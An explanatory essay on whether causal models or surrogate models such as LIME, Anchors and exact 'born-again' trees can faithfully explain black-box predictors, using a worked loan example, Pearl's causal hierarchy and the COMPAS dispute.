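# Causal and correlational machine learning as ways to explain what a model is doing

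## The claim and the causal terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can give the records of past borrowers to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's predictions match those records well. If people from certain postcodes repaid more often, the model can use the postcode, whether or not living there affects repayment. Correlational machine learning is training a model this way, on any statistical pattern that helps it predict, regardless of cause and effect. Most predictive models are trained like this. In lending, according to S&P Global's *Causal AI*, this means predicting default for customers who resemble past defaulters.

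Many of these models are black boxes, whose computation is secret or too complicated for a person to follow. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal, or a regulator looking for discrimination, still needs a reason. Analysts often supply one by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box's outputs, and then reading the surrogate as an explanation of the black box. Fidelity and faithfulness are two different measures of such an explanation's quality. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original's on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, not just the output itself.

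Causal machine learning covers methods that represent, assume or learn which variables cause which. Its advocates recommend it for several purposes, including doing away with surrogates.

### What causaLens promises

causaLens, a company that sells causal software to businesses, makes the boldest version of that argument in an undated web page, *Explainable AI (XAI) doesn't explain enough*. Its running example is a bank that turns down a mortgage application from someone called Sam. The company argues that building a second model to explain the first "undermines confidence". Because the second model is an approximation, nobody can fully trust its explanations, and so nobody can fully trust the original model either. According to the company, a causal model needs no second model, its explanations are "always faithful to the model", and a firm can guarantee to regulators "how the model will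 behave in all circumstances", including unprecedented ones.

This is sales copy. The page reports no experiment to support the guarantee, and causaLens still has a commercial interest in causal methods, which it now uses in the AI agents it sells as "Digital Workers", according to its *R&D Hub*. Others make similar claims, though. The World Economic Forum opinion article *What is 'Causal AI' and why will it become increasingly important?* describes causal models as inherently explainable because of how people construct them, and lists loan approval among their uses.

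The pitch bundles several assertions, and evidence for one need not support the others:

- A surrogate is a poor guide to the model it imitates. Academic researchers make this objection too. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that matching a model's predictions does not guarantee matching the way it reaches them.
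- Anyone can read a causal model directly, so the explanation cannot drift away from the computation.
- The causal diagram is right about the world. causaLens writes that it describes all the cause-and-effect relationships in the data, which is a statement about borrowers and has nothing to do with software.
- The model's behaviour is predictable under conditions that nobody has seen before.
- None of this costs accuracy. The company expects a better causal model to perform better as well.

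The promise about behaviour could mean, on a weak reading, that a firm can find out what its model will output on a given input or, on a strong one, that the output will be sensible. A firm can do the first with any deterministic program, including a neural network, by running it, so no causal structure is needed. causaLens' *Why Causal AI?* suggests that the company means the strong reading, since it faults popular explanation tools because they "cannot guarantee the model will always act sensibly" on data unlike the past. Whether an output is sensible depends on what happens next in the world, which a firm cannot determine from its own model.

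### Seeing, doing and imagining

Testing these assertions requires some terms, most of them from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An invented loan market can illustrate them. Each applicant has a high income or not (I), owns a home or not (H), and repays or not (Y), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of applicants have a high income. Of those, 90% own a home, compared with 10% of the rest. High earners repay 90% of the time and everyone else 50% of the time. Owning a home has no effect on repayment.

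A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph here has two arrows, I → H and I → Y, and none between H and Y. Income (I) is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together. S&P Global's example is warm weather, which raises both ice cream sales and drownings.

A structural causal model adds numbers to the graph. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: background variables that factors outside the model determine, the variables inside the model, a function that fixes each inside variable from its direct causes and its background factors, and a probability distribution over the background variables. One such model for the loan market is

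I = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
H = 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.8 × I, otherwise 0
Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.5 + 0.4 × I, otherwise 0

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, all values equally likely. They stand for everything the model leaves out, such as an inheritance, a taste for renting or an illness. H does not appear in the equation for Y.

Now take 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 high earners, 450 own homes; of the 500 others, 50 do. Among the 500 owners, then, 90% have a high income, and the repayment rate is

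P(Y=1 | H=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Among the 500 non-owners only 10% have a high income, so

P(Y=1 | H=0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

A bank's records will show a gap of 32 percentage points between owners and non-owners. The gap is real, and using it improves the predictions of a model that does not have income as an input.

Suppose instead that a government gives every applicant a home. This is an intervention, written do(H=1): somebody sets H from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, the line for H becomes simply H = 1. In the graph, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the operation, the arrows into H disappear. Incomes stay where they were, half high and half not, so

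P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Taking away everyone's home also gives a repayment rate of 0.70, the same as the population's rate before any intervention. Yang and Bareinboim give an example with the same structure in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, where diet affects both body mass and cholesterol. Setting body mass by intervention does not change the distribution of cholesterol.

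The general recipe for a graph like this one appears in Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Take the repayment rate at each income level, then average those rates using the share of each income level in the whole population:

P(Y | do(H)) = Σᵢ P(Y | H, I=i) × P(I=i).

The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | H) averages the same rates but weights them by the distribution of incomes among people who own (or don't own) a home. The different weights account for the whole difference between 0.86 and 0.70.

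A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a low-income applicant who rented and defaulted would have repaid as a homeowner. To calculate the answer, we first infer the background factors from what happened (the default means that U₃ was at least 0.5), then set H to 1, and then run the equations again with the same background factors. The applicant still defaults, because H does not appear in the equation for Y.

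Pearl arranges these questions in three levels:

| Level | Question about loans | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association ("seeing") | How many owners repay, and how many non-owners? | 86% and 54% |
| Intervention ("doing") | How many applicants would repay if all had homes, or if none did? | 70% either way |
| Counterfactual ("imagining") | Of those who rented and defaulted, how many would have repaid as owners? | None |

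In the loan market, the records show an effect where there is none, but records can also make a harmful drug look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that saves every patient with a natural resistance to a disease and kills every patient without it. Only a quarter of the population is resistant. But resistant patients tend to show a symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with that symptom, so about 74% of the patients who take it are resistant. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official gave it to no one. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug.

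### What the records leave open

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and more lower-level data cannot replace it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates this rule. Bareinboim and colleagues made it precise by proving that, for almost all structural causal models (in a technical sense), data from a lower level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Pearl puts deep learning on the bottom level with textbook curve-fitting, despite its successes, because it optimizes some property of observed data. This placement is based on training data and has exceptions. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, under intervention.

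So the 0.70 depends on the graph as well as the records. Suppose someone instead draws H → I → Y, on the theory that owning a home raises people's incomes, perhaps by letting them take in lodgers. This graph fits the records just as well and passes the same check, that owners and non-owners with equal incomes repay at equal rates. But under this graph, giving people homes would raise their incomes, and P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) would be 0.86. No quantity of loan records can settle which number is right, but an experiment or knowledge about housing and wages could.

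Pearl notes that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies nothing that the data could contradict, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions drawn into the graph. This matters for the vendor's product because causaLens says its workflow starts with a graph that algorithms and domain experts derive from observational data. The experts are necessary, and if they choose the wrong arrows, the software will compute the wrong effect without any sign of error.

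### Causes of an outcome and causes of a prediction

The causes discussed so far, such as incomes, homes and drugs, are all in the world. A predictor's output also has causes within the predictor, whose inputs and internal quantities determine the output step by step. We can draw these steps as a causal graph too, but it may look nothing like the causal graph of the world.

Dominici and colleagues describe a model that might predict heart attacks effectively with a rule that runs from lung cancer to smoking and from smoking to heart attack. The rule is sensible for prediction, since a patient with lung cancer has quite probably smoked, but it gets the first link backwards, because smoking causes lung cancer. Changing the lung cancer entry in the model changes its estimate of smoking, whereas curing a patient's lung cancer doesn't change their history of smoking. A diagram of the rule can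 therefore describe the model exactly and still be wrong about the patient. Dominici and colleagues use the term "causal opacity" for the difficulty of understanding a model's decision process, and "causal discovery" for finding mechanisms in the world. They point out that solving the first problem neither requires nor implies solving the second.

In the loan market, a feature can affect the model's score without affecting repayment. Suppose the bank sees only home ownership and uses a fully transparent model that scores owners 0.86 and everyone else 0.54. Changing the ownership entry on an application from 0 to 1 causes the score to rise by 0.32, but giving the applicant a house does not change their chance of repayment. "You scored low because you rent" is therefore a true explanation of the bank's decision, though an applicant could reasonably take it to mean that buying a house would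 make them a safer borrower, which is false.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British academic group working on healthcare AI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. An explanation tool called ReX showed that the classification depended on the patient's eyeball, not the tumour. ReX looks for features of an image that suffice to produce the classification, so it correctly identified the eyeball as a cause of the model's output, even though eyeballs do not cause brain cancer. An explainer can evidently be causal in this sense even when the predictor has learned nothing causal about the disease.

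causaLens moves between the two senses in its own example. Its loan diagram has green and red arrows for the positive and negative drivers of creditworthiness, which are facts about borrowers, and the caption adds that the bank can pinpoint why Sam's application failed, which is a fact about the bank's decision. The same diagram can do both jobs only if the bank's model really computes along those arrows and the arrows are also right about borrowers. The company knows the distinction. In causaLens' *Truly Explainable AI* it complains that "explainability" usually refers to the logic of an algorithm when people want to know about conditions in the world, and it offers causal models as a source of both.

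Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes the most ambitious academic case that questions about explanation are really causal questions, and he is careful to separate the predictive model from the causal model of the world. He defines a complete and accurate answer as the one that the true structural causal model would give, and proves that having the true model is both sufficient and necessary for answering six standard questions about data, models and decisions. The proof of necessity shows less than it seems to, because it assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model must get at least one of them wrong. Karimi presents the result as an ideal to approximate. He concedes that the true model of the world is rarely available, and that explanations based on correlation may be good enough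 for spotting patterns or biases.

When the predictor is a neural network, by contrast, anyone with its files has every one of its equations and can intervene on any of them, which no epidemiologist can do with a population. Karimi therefore treats the network itself as a structural causal model, with its layers and outputs as the variables. But nobody can follow billions of small arithmetic steps, and Dominici and colleagues add that fixing the brightness of one pixel reveals little about whether a network relies on a person's gender. Fitting a surrogate is one way around the problem of size.

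## How a surrogate is built and scored

To build a surrogate, an analyst chooses inputs, runs the black box on them, fits a simple model to its outputs, and measures how well the two models agree, ideally on inputs not used in the fitting. A surrogate for a bank's model predicts which applicants the model would reject, regardless of whether they would have repaid. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the black box and can run it on as many invented applicants as time allows.

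### Copying a whole model

An early example is TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that turns a neural network into a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions ending in a prediction. Programs that grow trees directly from data tend to run short of it, because each question divides the examples among its branches and the last questions rest on only a few. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this by having the network label artificial examples. To choose a question partway down the tree, TREPAN generates cases that fit all the earlier answers on that branch. It fills in each feature at random, according to how common its values are in the training data, and runs the network on the result. It considers at least 1,000 real and artificial cases before settling on a question. It extends the tree wherever

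reach × (1 − fidelity)

is highest, where reach is the share of cases that arrive at that point in the tree and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network already agree. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 questions to keep the trees readable, although one question can combine several conditions, such as whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms.

On held-out examples from four datasets, the surrogate trees matched the networks' classifications 85.7% to 95.9% of the time. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the surrogate 81.8%, and an ordinary tree grown from the patient records 71.0%. Although the surrogate predicted well, it agreed with the network on only 94.1% of patients, so about one patient in 17 would get an explanation of a diagnosis that the network hadn't made.

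Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that a tree may have to grow too deep to read in order to imitate a complex model. They use if-then rules instead, each with its own fidelity and coverage (the share of cases it applies to), so a reader can see which rules to distrust. A large set of rules is also hard to read, so they arrange theirs in a hierarchy.

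A surrogate can be a linear model instead of a set of rules. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Analysts use linear models to copy whole models, and the best-known method for explaining single predictions usually produces one too.

### Copying a model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME fits a new surrogate for each prediction that somebody wants explained, and the surrogate only has to match the black box on similar inputs. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes thousands of variants by deleting random words and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a short list of words, with a weight for each, that reproduces the classifier's answers on the variants. Variants that keep most of the original words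 count for more.

Formally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box and x is the input to explain. The first term is the weighted local error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of which words are present. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the original grows. A variant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02, so σ determines what counts as "local". The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with up to K features and to infinity for those with more. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME picks the features with the Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits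 their weights by least squares.

In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's surrogate was only approximate, but it revealed a problem by giving high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. A word count confirmed the problem, showing that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a correlation that would not help it classify posts outside this dataset.

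Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where the method fails. If the black box responds strongly non-linearly even to small changes, no linear surrogate will fit. And a surrogate that can only refer to patches of an image cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". They suggest estimating the fit on the variants and showing it to the user. They call this estimate "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity.

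### Rules with a stated precision

A linear surrogate also doesn't specify which inputs it applies to. In a review that calls a film "not bad", LIME might give "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will be wrong.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, responded with explanations in the form of if-then rules. A rule A that is true of the input x is an anchor if

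P(f(z) = f(x) | A is true of z) ≥ τ,

where z is a random variant of x and τ is a threshold that the user picks, 0.95 in their examples. For the film review, the anchor is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". When both words are there, the model predicts a positive review at least 95% of the time, and when either is missing the rule makes no prediction. For a model of 400 trees that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less.

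The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To save queries, the algorithm samples most heavily from the candidates that are still hard to tell apart, and it stops when a rule meets the threshold with enough statistical confidence. If several rules qualify, it chooses the one that applies to the most variants. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

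An anchor can be as long as the input allows, however. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) note that a rule listing every feature of the input has perfect precision and explains nothing. The search isn't guaranteed to find a rule close to the shortest. The precision also depends on how the software makes variants of the input. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and pasted a different picture over the rest, which they admit is "quite unrealistic". An anchor that holds for 95% of these collages could hold for a larger or smaller share of ordinary photographs.

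### Fidelity depends on the inputs

The same dependence affects every fidelity score. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the disagreement between a surrogate g and a black box f as

D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

the average squared difference between their outputs when the inputs X come from a stated distribution. If both models answer only yes (1) or no (0), this is the share of inputs on which they disagree.

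The loan market from the previous section shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose the black box approves exactly the high earners and the surrogate approves exactly the homeowners. Of the 1,000 applicants, 450 are high earners who own homes and 450 are low earners who rent, and the models agree on these 900. If the analyst invents applicants by drawing income and home ownership separately, as TREPAN would when choosing its first question, half of them will be high-earning renters or low-earning owners, and the models will disagree on that half.

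| Inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The bank's real applicants | 90% |
| Invented applicants, with income and ownership drawn separately | 50% |
| High-earning renters and low-earning owners only | 0% |

Neither model has changed between the rows. Researchers also use different formulas to calculate fidelity. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports the percentage of matching classifications, while *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square error over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a chosen radius. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), "fidelity" is an average loss, so lower fidelity is better. Readers need to know both the formula and the inputs to interpret a fidelity figure.

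Burger tested what an average can hide. He trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points on a plane and picked 50 points where the network was almost evenly split. Around each one he scattered random inputs and fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability. Within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen point, the average squared disagreement was 0.109. Beyond 0.7 it was 0.044. Only 4.3% of the inputs fell in the inner region, so the overall figure was

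0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054,

about half the disagreement near the point that the surrogate was there to explain. This was a hard test, because the network's output changes fastest at the boundary between classes, and the surrogates were ordinary logistic regressions without LIME's distance weights.

A second experiment applied LIME's fitting procedure to Adult, US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Burger trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) on six features and explained their outputs for 250 people. For each person, he fitted surrogates to inputs from six sources and scored them all on the 50 most similar people in held-out data. Five of the sources resampled or shuffled the records of real, similar people. The sixth was LIME's own generator, which draws each feature separately from its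 distribution in the whole training set.

The surrogates fitted to real or shuffled records had almost identical disagreement, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling the records changed which feature had the largest weight for 16% to 20% of people, compared with 8% when Burger only drew a new sample. With LIME's own generator, disagreement rose to 0.0172 and the top feature differed from the reference for 90% of people. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's inputs as unusual, compared with 10% of real held-out records. Burger doesn't attribute this to any one cause, because LIME's generator differs from the others in several ways. Scoring on similar real people also favours surrogates fitted to such people, although that is a sensible test if the explanation is for one of them.

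Invented inputs can be impossible as well as unusual. When Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of the Adult dataset, about 73% of the resulting inputs broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, and the noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. LIME's own generator broke a constraint only 0.2% of the time, but it was tested on a set of features that left out capital gains and losses.

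A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still predict the actual outcomes less accurately than the model does. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks on synthetic and real datasets. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small remaining disagreement between surrogate and network can contain all the nonlinear patterns that the network learned.

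### Good on average, wrong for the reader

LIME's surrogate may not reproduce the output it explains. If a model gives an applicant an interest rate of 8%, the weights in the explanation can add up to a different rate, because LIME minimizes an average error over many variants of the input. Koriche and colleagues call it "anchoring" (unrelated to the Anchors method) when a surrogate is required to match the model's output on the input being explained. SHAP, another popular way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, satisfies this requirement.

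Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two new methods that enforce anchoring. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each, using five features per explanation. LIME missed the network's output in all 160 cases. A fitted line rarely passes exactly through a given point, so small misses are expected, but some of these were large. On an output scale from −1 to 1, the average miss ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on one called Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the miss was more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes.

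They also measured "relevance error", which is closer to what a reader cares about. Suppose an explanation says that a model approved a loan because the applicant earns at least $65,000 and has little debt. If the model refuses 2% of the other applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. For linear explanations, the comparison covers all inputs with the same weighted sum as the original input.

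LIME often had the better fidelity. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its error was 0.094, against 0.104 for the new method that searches for the best anchored explanation. But LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The difference was usually modest, with LIME's error 1.3 times as high at the median, though on a credit approval dataset LIME's error was 0.043 against 0.007. The results varied a great deal between predictions, and Koriche and colleagues, unlike LIME's creators, had designed their methods with relevance in mind.

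They also proved that anchoring makes fidelity a more useful score. For an anchored explanation with k features,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e⁻ᶜ)ᵏ × fidelity error,

where c is larger when the sampled inputs stay closer to the original. At the settings above (k = 5 and c = 1) the multiplier is about 4.8, so a small enough fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error. Without anchoring the guarantee disappears, and on one dataset LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error.

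### Surrogates that match on every input

causaLens argues that nobody can fully trust a surrogate because it is an approximation. This is true of the surrogates described so far, but some are exact. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, start with a random forest and construct a single decision tree that gives the same classification on every possible input. The idea of a "born-again" tree is older, but as *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) recounts, the original problem was to find the tree that best represents a model under a given probability distribution.

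Exactness is possible because every question in these forests asks whether a feature is above some threshold. Together, the thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes. All inputs inside a box get the same answers from every tree, so the forest's vote is constant there, and a tree that is right about every box is right about every input. To find the shallowest such tree, the algorithm works through regions made of boxes. If the forest gives one class throughout a region, the tree needs no further questions there. Otherwise the algorithm considers each possible cut and computes

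depth of region = 1 + the larger of the depths of its two parts,

keeping the cut with the smallest result. It stores every answer for reuse and skips cuts that can't improve on the best one so far.

An exact tree has perfect fidelity under any distribution of inputs. If an auditor traces every branch of the tree and finds that none refuses an applicant who earns more than $100,000, the forest never refuses such an applicant either. The guarantee covers only the final class, not how close the vote was, and the tree repeats all of the forest's mistakes. According to *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026), Vidal and colleagues call such a tree "faithful", while others call it "predictively equivalent" or "functionally identical". All three terms refer to outputs, and whether equal outputs imply equal internals is a separate question.

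The drawback is often the surrogate's size. Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep, on six datasets. A leaf is an endpoint where a tree gives its prediction.

| Model | Average number of leaves | Same class as the forest on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Original forest (all ten trees) | 51 | n/a |
| Exact tree with the least depth | 567 | Yes |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227 | Yes |
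| Least-depth tree after pruning | 33 | Not guaranteed |

The size of the smallest exact tree varies widely between datasets. On one it had 12 leaves, fewer than the 43 in the forest it replaced, but on breast cancer data it had 890, too many for anyone to take in. Much of the tree covers regions with no training examples, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. Pruning removes these branches and barely affects accuracy (80.3% on average, against 80.4%). But the pruned tree can differ from the forest on inputs unlike the training data, which is where causaLens says surrogates fail firms.

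Finding an exact tree can also take a lot of computation. The number of boxes multiplies with each feature, so ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which is conjectured to be false. Even checking that a given tree is exact is NP-hard. Finding the exact tree with the fewest leaves took about 23 minutes for the breast cancer forest and under a second for three of the others. A faster version of the algorithm does not guarantee the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact one. It averaged 0.28 seconds, produced trees with about 20% more leaves, and handled a dataset with 50 features and more than 130,000 examples in under a minute.

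Another option is to keep several of the trees and reweight their votes so that every classification stays the same. Vidal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that exactness was typically unachievable for neural networks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that better algorithms and hardware have made some of the general-purpose solvers used for such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but they still list scale as an important challenge.

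## What agreement on outputs leaves unknown

Two models can produce the same outputs and still work differently inside, and nearly equal outputs are even weaker evidence that they work the same way. Suppose the two loan rules from the previous section swap roles, so that the bank's model approves every homeowner and the surrogate is "approve if income is high". They still agree on 90% of the bank's real applicants, but on only 50% if an analyst flips a coin to mark each applicant as "owner" or "renter".

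The 90% agreement overstates how well the surrogate explains the model. The surrogate's reasons are wrong for everyone, including the 900 people whose decisions it predicts correctly, because the model never uses income. "Approved because of a high income" is false for all 450 high-earning owners, and "refused because of a low income" is false for all 450 low-earning renters.

The coin flips exposed this mismatch without anyone opening the model, but some differences don't show up on any input. Imagine that the bank has a second model, which works in two steps (I is income and H is home ownership, as before):

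M = 1 if I and H differ, otherwise 0
Approve if M and I differ

For a high-earning owner, M is 0 and I is 1, so the model approves. For a low-earning owner, M is 1 and I is 0, so it also approves. For renters, M always equals I, so it refuses. The two-step model therefore approves exactly the homeowners, as the original does, and an auditor who can only submit applications cannot tell them apart. An auditor with the code could, because only the two-step model contains M, and holding M at 0 would make it approve exactly the high earners.

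The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture (*Process-Constituted Intelligence*, 2026). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction for explanations of neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness, or fidelity, if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate states it describes at each layer closely match the model's over a stated set of inputs. The rule "approve homeowners" has perfect behavioural faithfulness to the two-step model but leaves out M. Most surrogates can't meet the stricter standard; a list of feature weights from LIME, for example, describes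 no intermediate states.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks and proved that no number of trials can distinguish them if an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. In one network, signals loop back among four noisy units, while in the other they only move forward along a chain. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. The equivalence holds only at that delay, so it is less general than the one between the bank's two models.

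Ordinary training also produces networks with the same outputs but different internals. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest group of units that carried the running answer in each network, they replaced units' values with those from another string and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The group had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

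They ran a similar comparison on ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models completed sentences with the right name between 91% and 99% of the time. The answer depended on one attention head (a component that moves information between words) in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest group they found had five heads. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pair, because models with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes.

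### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known attack on surrogates is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original's computation would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. The exact trees that Vidal and colleagues extract from random forests are a counterexample to part of this, since they match every output while computing it differently. But they do little to weaken her conclusion, because a bank with an exact tree that people can read may as well use the tree.

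A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She argues that people therefore can't trust the surrogate's explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. causaLens makes the same argument. Distrust of the black box doesn't follow, because a bad description of a model is not evidence that the model predicts badly. An analyst who can run both models on a case can also see whether they disagree on it.

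When a surrogate agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, those cases are a bigger problem than the 10% where they disagree, because the surrogate might use completely different features to produce the same outputs. Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well using the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A judge who read that would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

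Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place. One example, from an algorithm called CORELS, predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

This list's error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. The list is both the model and the explanation, so the two can't differ. It uses age to predict offending without claiming that turning 21 makes a man law-abiding. The weakness of surrogates is therefore as good a reason to use a short list of rules as to use the causal models that causaLens sells.

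Researchers disagree about how widely readable models can replace black boxes. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that many developers see a significant gain in accuracy from deep networks in tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, in the journal *AI & Society*, consider what to do if surrogates don't work and readable models don't scale, a pressing question now that large general-purpose models are widespread.

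### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of a surrogate that misled people. The company Northpointe sold it to US courts, which use it in bail and parole decisions. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, though probably not very complicated.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of them to predict who would get a medium or high score. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Consider a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. The regression's constant is −1.526 and its coefficient for being black is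 0.477, so his chance of a medium or high score is

1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 17.9% if he is white, and
1 / (1 + e^(1.526 − 0.477)) = 25.9% if he is black.

The second figure is 45% higher than the first, which matches the number ProPublica publicised. ProPublica wrote in its news story that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the regression could not show whether COMPAS uses race. COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, and the public data included none of the 22 items about work, education and substance abuse, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. If the answers to these items differ by race on average, a regression without them will attribute some of their effect to race, even if COMPAS doesn't use race at all.

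Age may cause a similar error. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that changes with age at a constant rate. To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history and so should reflect little besides age. These scores dropped by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 per year after that, forming a curve rather than a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

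They fault ProPublica for assuming that scores change linearly with age. ProPublica's published regression actually uses three age bands, but bands can also mislead. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band, although the reconstructed curve puts their raw scores about 0.74 apart. If the black defendants in a band are younger on average, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

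Only Northpointe can check the reconstruction of COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues admit that they can't verify their hypotheses. COMPAS might use race, a close proxy for race, or neither, and ProPublica's regression doesn't show which.

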